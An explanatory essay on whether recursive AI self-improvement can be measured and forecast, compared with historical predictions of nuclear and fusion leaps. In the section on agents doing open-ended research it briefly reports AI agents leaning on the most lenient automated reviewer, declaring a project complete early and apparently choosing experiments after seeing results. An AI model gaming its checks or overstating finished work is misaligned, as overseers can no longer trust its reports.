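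Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that handing work to AI is speeding up its AI development. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that engineers merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated producing four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic says these figures, too, probably overstate the real gain.

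Part of the reason is that people still have to check the code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck. Suppose a project used to spend 40 days on writing code, 20 on reviewing it and 40 on experiments. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the project takes 65 days instead of 100. If there is also twice as much code to review, it takes 85 days, which is less than 1.2 times as fast as before.

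Even a reliable figure for the speed-up would measure only how much AI helps research, while a multiplication factor would measure how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. Suppose AI makes research at one laboratory three times as fast as it would be without AI, and the next model gives the same speed-up. AI helps a great deal there, but the improvement has added nothing to the feedback. At another laboratory, successive models make research 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 times as fast. AI contributes less to the second laboratory's work, but the feedback is stronger because each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

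METR's time horizon also measures capability. It is the length of task, measured by how long the work takes a human, that an AI system can complete about half the time. A longer horizon may make AI more useful in research, but the figure doesn't show by how much, or whether AI or a larger computing budget produced the improvement. Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time doesn't show how much they contribute to further AI progress, just as a count of the neutrons in a pile doesn't show how many new fissions they cause.

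In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's claim is about what AI can do with supervision, so it could be true whether the loop's strength is 0.2 or 1.2.

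METR has since measured something closer to the speed of progress, in an 11-week assessment of Anthropic from August to October. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı* reports that METR used confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on certain tasks since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that this estimate is very uncertain, and that AI was not yet making large autonomous contributions to the critical stages of training new models.

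An acceleration of 1.9 times is large, but it could have several causes. Laboratories have been adding staff and computing power, which could explain part of it, while the loop's strength describes what would happen if both were held fixed. A one-off gain from adopting coding agents would also speed up progress for a while, even if later models added little to it.

In informal surveys cited in the same assessment, staff put their productivity gains as high as twelvefold, though METR warned that this was not firm evidence. Over the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues used, a twelvefold gain would give a loop strength of 1.01, just above the threshold. But the laboratory's models were improving only about twice as fast, so either the staff greatly overestimated their gains or most of the extra work didn't improve the models.

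### Agents on open-ended research

Independent researchers have tested whether AI agents can do a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. R&D World describes the experiment in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and access to graphics processors and the open web. They couldn't see the original papers, whose authors then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would.

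The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had read the literature, set up the computers, run hundreds of experiments and written everything up without help. They were much worse at deciding which ideas deserved computing time and at recognising when an approach had failed. One reviewer found the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results.

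The agents had to review their own drafts with several automated tools, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. Over dozens of rounds, an agent's own review never recommended acceptance. Yet the agents largely failed to fix the problems and gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. They also used less than half of their budgets, and one declared its project complete seven hours early.

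Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred approaches like their own. A separate run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results, so the problem is less likely to be specific to Claude.

Anthropic's agents worked on an AI safety problem that humans had chosen: whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Business Standard reports that the agents came close to solving it in more than 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers made modest progress in about a week.

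The results may differ because some research is much easier to check. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. An agent can try thousands of changes to a program and keep those that make it faster. It has no similar score for judging whether a research question is worth pursuing. AI could therefore strengthen the feedback loop considerably in work with clear scores, while people are still needed to choose research directions.

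Kirgis and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no human guidance, so their experiment is weak evidence about laboratories where researchers redirect the agents every few hours. It is stronger evidence that a laboratory could not yet remove its researchers and keep the feedback loop going.

### Whether computing power would stall the loop

AI researchers have to test ideas as well as think of them, and the tests use computing power. If better AI supplies a million times as much thinking but the number of chips stays the same, progress may stall because there aren't enough chips to test the ideas. How soon that happens depends on how well the extra thinking can replace experiments, for example by helping researchers choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

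Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift from one input to another when prices change. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, and companies respond by using 2 percent more computing power per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output.

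The table shows research effort when labour grows and computing power stays fixed. It uses the standard constant-elasticity formula, with both inputs weighted equally and initial research effort set to 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 |

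Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared computing power per employee with wages and the price of renting chips.

In their basic version, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour is 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to labour, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace some of the employees' work. If so, algorithms could improve explosively on existing chips, provided that new ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly.

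Their other version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. AI models have grown much larger, and if researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each test gets more expensive even as computing power gets cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking is worthless without extra experiments. An explosion on existing chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improved, in which case even a fixed number of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

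Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. The basic one has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the companies' training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. For the version with experiments, they had only one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, which put research at a third of the amount used for training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

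The ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, which is nine to one instead of one to three. Such an error wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's results if it were the same every year, but a ratio that changed from year to year would affect them.

Even in the basic version, the elasticity isn't consistently above one. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, but in their own model a value below one makes computing power and labour complements rather than substitutes. A value just below one might make little practical difference for a long time. With equal weights on computing power and labour, an elasticity of 0.5 limits research effort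 to twice its starting level, however much labour AI adds, while 0.89 limits it to roughly 300 times that level.

AI could also loosen the limit by getting more information from each experiment. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu assume that this ability to predict stays fixed, so their estimates leave out a possible benefit of better AI.

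Computing power could hold back the loop in another way, if better algorithms work only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T at 4, raising A from 2 to 4 doubles capability from 8 to 16. Raising A to 400 adds nothing more until T grows. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for a different kind.

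A laboratory could settle much of this by randomly varying how much labour and computing power its teams get and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents instead of people for the labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

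### Looking for an inverse-count plot

An AI version of Fermi's inverse-count plot would need a quantity that laboratories or outsiders can measure repeatedly, and a known value at which the feedback loop becomes self-sustaining. The table lists the most plausible candidates for that quantity.

| Candidate | Value at the threshold | Main fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Unknown | The loop could stay subcritical at 100 percent or pass the threshold well before it |
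| Speed of AI progress | Unknown | It also rises with spending and staff |
| Share of technical advances that come from AI | Unknown | Several people and models may contribute to one advance |
| Share of research budgets spent on running AI | 51 percent at the lowest, and possibly unreachable | No laboratory publishes it, and its link to research effort rests on old data |
| Research effort gained per point of capability | About 15 percent | Nobody has measured it directly |

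Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic intends its measurements to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor fully autonomously. The automation index would reach its maximum of 100 percent quite soon if it kept rising as it has since February, but that wouldn't mean the industry had crossed this threshold.

The gain in research effort per point is the closest counterpart to Fermi's plot. Burtsev also thinks the most informative sign would be successive improvements in AI's research ability becoming more effective at producing further ones. He suggests this might be detectable before the most visible acceleration.

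A laboratory could measure part of this feedback with a trial in which some researchers use the newest model and others use an older one. The trial would have to be large if the models were close in ability. If researchers' output typically varies by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and the models are one point apart, distinguishing a 9 percent gain from a 15 percent gain at a standard level of confidence would take nearly 900 researchers in each group. With models five points apart, the two possibilities differ much more, and about 35 researchers in each group would be enough. The wider gap would make the trial practical, but the result would be an average over five points and could miss a recent rise.

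The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the return to research and on how much capability comes from better algorithms. If algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three times, the threshold is about 7 percent, and the rough estimate of 9 percent already exceeds it. Fermi did not have this problem, because his corrected inverse count would reach zero at the critical size regardless of the exact properties of his graphite.

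Laboratories could reduce much of the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending, how quickly their algorithms improve and how many of their advances come from AI. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in October that no leading laboratory systematically reports how much of its research it has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI's ideas.

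## How typical the nuclear case is among predicted leaps

The atomic bomb is probably the best-known leap that physicists predicted from theory, partly because they were right. Few people remember Szilard's mistaken hope that beryllium would sustain a chain reaction. Suppose theorists predict twenty leaps and four of them happen. If popular histories cover all four successes but only two of the sixteen failures, their readers will think that two-thirds of such predictions come true, when the real rate is one in five.

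A fair test would also include leaps that theorists wrongly expected, failed to foresee, or correctly ruled out. AI Impacts has collected leaps that happened. The failed predictions most comparable to fission come from attempts to release energy by fusion.

### Ten large leaps

AI Impacts started with technologies that its researchers, or people who answered its request for suggestions, thought might have advanced suddenly. It examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities that put progress at least ten years ahead of the previous trend, including 39 that put it at least a century ahead. Many of these trends were based on short or patchy records. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only ten events that put a technology more than a century ahead of a clear trend.

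Grace doesn't sort the ten by whether anyone predicted them, so the last column below is a rough classification based mostly on her accounts of their causes.

| Event | Years ahead of trend | Main cause | Foretold by theory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | More than 1,000 | A much larger stone structure | No |
| Steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | About 400 | One engineer's wish to build an enormous ship | No |
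| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships | Partly, but telegraphs already worked on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | A better cable | Partly |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | Perhaps the wish to frighten Parisians | No |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Aeroplanes gained enough range | No, but trends pointed to it |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | More than 100 | Unclear, though it used a new theory of bridge design | No |
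| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 | Fission | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range | Largely |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 | A new kind of material | No, theory seemed to forbid it |

Nuclear weapons are the only clear case in which physicists worked out from a new theory that a leap was possible before anyone had a weaker working version.

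The intercontinental missile comes closest. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at the lowest speed that will carry it a distance R takes a time √(2R/g) to land, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It would cross the shortest Atlantic route, roughly 1,600 miles, in about 12 minutes, at an average speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series had crossed at 288 knots. Anyone who expected rockets to reach that range could have predicted that the speed record would rise at least twentyfold in one step.

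The transatlantic flight also depended on range. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed of 30 miles per hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. When an aeroplane had the range, in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Because earlier aeroplanes lacked the range, sixteen years of gradual improvement did not appear in the record of transatlantic speeds, much as the need for a critical mass ruled out weak nuclear weapons.

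The history of superconductors shows the risk of trusting theory too much. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists took the accepted theory, which dates from 1957, to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related one did so at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

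These ten events don't show how often technologies leap. AI Impacts (2019) found a large and clear discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, but warns that its cases are heavily skewed towards large leaps because it was looking for them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds 12 big discontinuities in a broader list of 50 technologies, and perhaps four of them would meet the stricter standard. That would be 8 percent, though this estimate rests on quicker judgements about each technology.

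Neither list shows how often predictions fail, because both start from technologies that people built. A leap that theorists predicted but nobody could produce would not appear in a record of ship sizes or bridge spans.

### The first hydrogen bomb design

Edward Teller proposed a hydrogen bomb in 1942. For most of the next decade he favoured a design later called the Classical Super, in which an atomic bomb would start fusion in a small part of a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Heat from the fusion would then spread the reaction through the rest.

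The design had a threshold somewhat like k = 1. Fusion had to heat the fuel faster than the fuel lost energy, mainly as radiation. According to Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952), Teller's group thought by 1946 this was likely in pure deuterium. They expected a weapon that weighed little more than an ordinary atomic bomb but released as much energy as a thousand of them. If they had been right, the leap from fission to fusion would have been nearly as large as the leap from TNT to fission.

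The group had not made a convincing calculation. Bethe's *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, explains that the full problem was too complicated for any computer of the time and that the simplified versions left out many important factors. President Truman nevertheless ordered a full-scale programme in January 1950.

That year the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, helped by Cornelius Everett, checked part of the design by hand. Starting the reaction required some tritium, a heavier and very scarce form of hydrogen that fuses more easily. According to *John Ward* (2020), a biography of a physicist who worked on the British bomb, Ulam and Everett found that the design would fizzle without unrealistic amounts of tritium. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that the reaction would probably not sustain itself in pure deuterium. In 1951 new measurements showed that deuterium nuclei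 fuse less readily than physicists had thought, which made the design look even less promising.

Bethe concluded that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong. He called the design "probably not feasible, certainly impractical", but did not consider the new calculations final.

Soviet physicists had the same trouble with their version, known as the Tube. According to *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (Ioffe, 2012), their estimates of the energy gained and lost roughly cancelled, while one important coefficient was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to 2. If the estimated ratio of gain to loss is one but could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true ratio could be anywhere from a half to two, which is too wide a range to determine whether the fuel will burn.

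Los Alamos tested fusion in May 1951, but on a mixture of deuterium and tritium that nobody seriously doubted would burn. The test could not show whether the reaction would spread through deuterium alone, which was in doubt.

The United States got a hydrogen bomb anyway, because early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, which used an atomic bomb to compress the fuel as well as heat it. The first full test, called Mike, released as much energy as about 10 million tons of TNT in November 1952. The device weighed around 80 tons, which made it much too heavy to use as a weapon, but it released about thirty times as much energy for its weight as Fat Man.

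Someone who predicted in 1946 that hydrogen bombs would work was therefore right, but for the wrong reasons about how they would do so. Bethe found the new idea about as surprising as the discovery of fission. He wrote that "such miracles" do happen in science but that it would be folly to count on them. He was not neutral, since he was defending Los Alamos against a book that accused it of delaying the bomb. But he also gave Teller credit, writing in 1952 that the 1950 calculations would have led nearly any other scientist to give up.

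### Ignition of the atmosphere

In 1942 Teller also raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen, and that the reaction would spread around the world. Physicists had to assess this without a test and with hardly any measurements of how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

In a report issued in 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dealt with this by overestimating the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release as much energy as possible. They then compared this heating with only one of the ways hot air loses energy, the radiation that electrons give off when they pass close to nuclei. That loss alone was at least 1.6 times the heating at every temperature.

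The margin of 1.6, which would be alarmingly small as a best estimate, was close to a worst case. At lower temperatures the loss was thousands of times the gain. A bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees, which no bomb came close to doing.

Time's *The Work of Many Men* quotes Teller as later saying that Konopinski "proved" fusion could not spread under any circumstances. The 1946 report was more cautious. It concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

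This forecast was correct, but successes of this kind are bound to look common, because nobody would have survived to record the failure if the physicists had been wrong.

### Muon-catalysed fusion

Nuclei normally need great heat to fuse because they repel each other. A muon is like an electron but about 207 times as heavy. When it replaces an electron in a hydrogen molecule, it pulls the two nuclei about 200 times closer together, and they can fuse even in cold hydrogen. The muon usually comes free afterwards and can cause another fusion.

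Charles Frank in Britain and Andrei Sakharov in the Soviet Union suggested muon-catalyzed fusion in the late 1940s. In 1956 Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley observed it by accident and briefly thought they had solved humanity's energy problems.

The difficulty is that the chain ends too soon. A muon lives for only about 2.2 millionths of a second, and now and then it sticks to the helium that fusion produces. If it sticks with probability s, and the chance that it decays before the next fusion is d, the average number of fusions per muon is roughly

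1/(s + d).

With deuterium and tritium, s is about 0.5 percent, so a muon would cause only about 200 fusions even if each were instantaneous. Experiments in the 1980s reached about 150 per muon.

Each fusion releases 17.6 million eV, so 150 release about 2.6 billion. Making a muon with a particle accelerator takes about 5 billion eV, so the process returns roughly half the energy put in. A power station would return much less. If it turned 40 percent of the heat into electricity, and the accelerator put half of that electricity into its beam, each muon would have to cause about 1,400 fusions to supply the energy for making the next one.

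The American physicist J. D. Jackson worked out the sticking problem in 1957, within months of the discovery. He could do so for much the same reasons that physicists could analyse a uranium pile. The same event repeats, and a few numbers that a laboratory can measure describe it. Jackson concluded that useful power was unlikely because those numbers were too low.

### Laser fusion

In 1972 John Nuckolls and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory in California proposed using lasers to crush a tiny pellet of deuterium and tritium until it ignited. Past a certain point, the helium nuclei from fusion would heat the fuel faster than it cooled, which would cause more fusion and more heating. They calculated that a pulse of about a kilojoule might be enough for the fusion to release as much energy as the laser delivered.

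Livermore built a series of lasers, each with much more energy than the last, but each fell short of ignition. The pellets didn't shrink evenly, small flaws in them grew during the collapse, and the hot gas around them scattered some of the laser light. The National Ignition Facility, completed in 2009 with a laser of nearly 2 megajoules, was supposed to reach ignition by 2012 but had produced only a few kilojoules of fusion energy by then.

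Then the yield rose very quickly:

| Date | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2021 | About 1.9 | 0.17 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | About 1.35 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 |

The fusion energy grew eightfold in about six months with almost no change in the laser. Most of the gain came from better pellets and small changes to the pulse. These had such a large effect because the fuel was close to the point where it heats itself. When the team tried to repeat the August result over the following months, their best shots produced about half as much energy.

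Nuckolls and his colleagues were right that there was a threshold and that yields would rise steeply beyond it. But it took fifty years, and about 2,000 times as much laser energy as they had calculated, for a fusion shot to release more energy than the laser delivered. The laser drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so passing the threshold did not bring a leap in power generation.

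### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* says the yield was three times what was expected, but these commonly cited figures make it 2.5 times.

The designers counted on lithium-6 in the fuel to supply tritium during the explosion and treated the other isotope, lithium-7, as inert. But fast neutrons can also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and leaves another neutron free. The extra fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

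The designers' model correctly predicted that the bomb would work, but it did not include this reaction, just as reactor theory had not included xenon-135. The lithium error was easier to avoid, because physicists could have found the reaction by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory.

Bravo is also a selected case, because a bomb that yields less than predicted gets less attention than one that yields more and contaminates the ocean around it. Castle Koon, another bomb in the same series, was supposed to yield the equivalent of about a million tons of TNT but yielded only 110,000. The prediction was off by a factor of about nine, a much larger error than Bravo's.

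### What made fission predictable

The physicists who predicted the behaviour of uranium had the advantage that the reaction consisted of enormous numbers of identical events. They could also measure each important constant separately, combine the constants into one number that determined the outcome, and test that number cheaply on a small scale.

Ioffe gives the formula that shows how this worked. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton derived most of it in 1940. For a pile so large that no neutrons escape,

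k = ν′ × φ × θ × ε.

Here ν′ is the number of new neutrons for each slow neutron that uranium-235 absorbs. φ is the chance that a new neutron slows down before anything absorbs it, and θ is the chance that a uranium-235 nucleus, rather than another kind, then absorbs it. The last factor, ε, accounts for the small increase from neutrons that cause fission before they slow down. With illustrative values of 2.07, 0.87, 0.58 and 1.03, k is about 1.08.

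An error of 1 percent in any factor changes k by only 1 percent, and physicists could improve one factor without reworking the others. The hardest factor to calculate was the chance that a neutron slows down without being captured, so in the early years both American and Soviet physicists fitted its constants to measurements instead of deriving them from theory. When the first Soviet heavy-water reactor started up in 1949, its behavior agreed very well with the theory.

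The fusion cases met these conditions to different degrees:

| Case | Forecast | Result | What the forecasters lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical Super | A thousand times the energy of an atomic bomb | Abandoned as impractical | Accurate constants, a fixed ratio of gain to loss, and small tests |
| Atmospheric ignition | No spreading reaction | None | Measured constants and any safe test, so they assumed the worst |
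| Muon-catalysed fusion | No useful power, after a brief hope | None so far | Very little |
| Laser fusion | Break-even at about a kilojoule | Break-even at about 2,000 times that | A way to calculate every loss, and cheap tests at the right scale |
| Castle Bravo | 6 million tons | 15 million tons | A measurement for lithium-7 |

Fusion reactions are as alike as fissions, so repetition alone didn't make these forecasts reliable. A pile's k stays nearly constant while the neutrons multiply, at least at low power. In the Classical Super, heating and cooling both depended on a temperature that would vary over time and from place to place, so the question couldn't be settled with a single number. Laser pellets also have flaws that differ from one shot to the next.

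Small tests were also much less informative for fusion. Physicists could measure the k of their materials in a column of graphite and uranium too small to go critical. But a small laser could not compress a pellet enough to show the losses that would matter at larger scale, and the Classical Super needed an atomic bomb just to ignite it.

The atomic bomb met the conditions less well than the pile did, because physicists could not test nearly critical assemblies until late 1944. They could still be confident that a bomb was possible, since even with rough values for the constants, a large enough mass of pure uranium-235 was well above the threshold. For the Classical Super, the estimated energy gain and loss were so close that an ordinary error in one constant could change which was larger.
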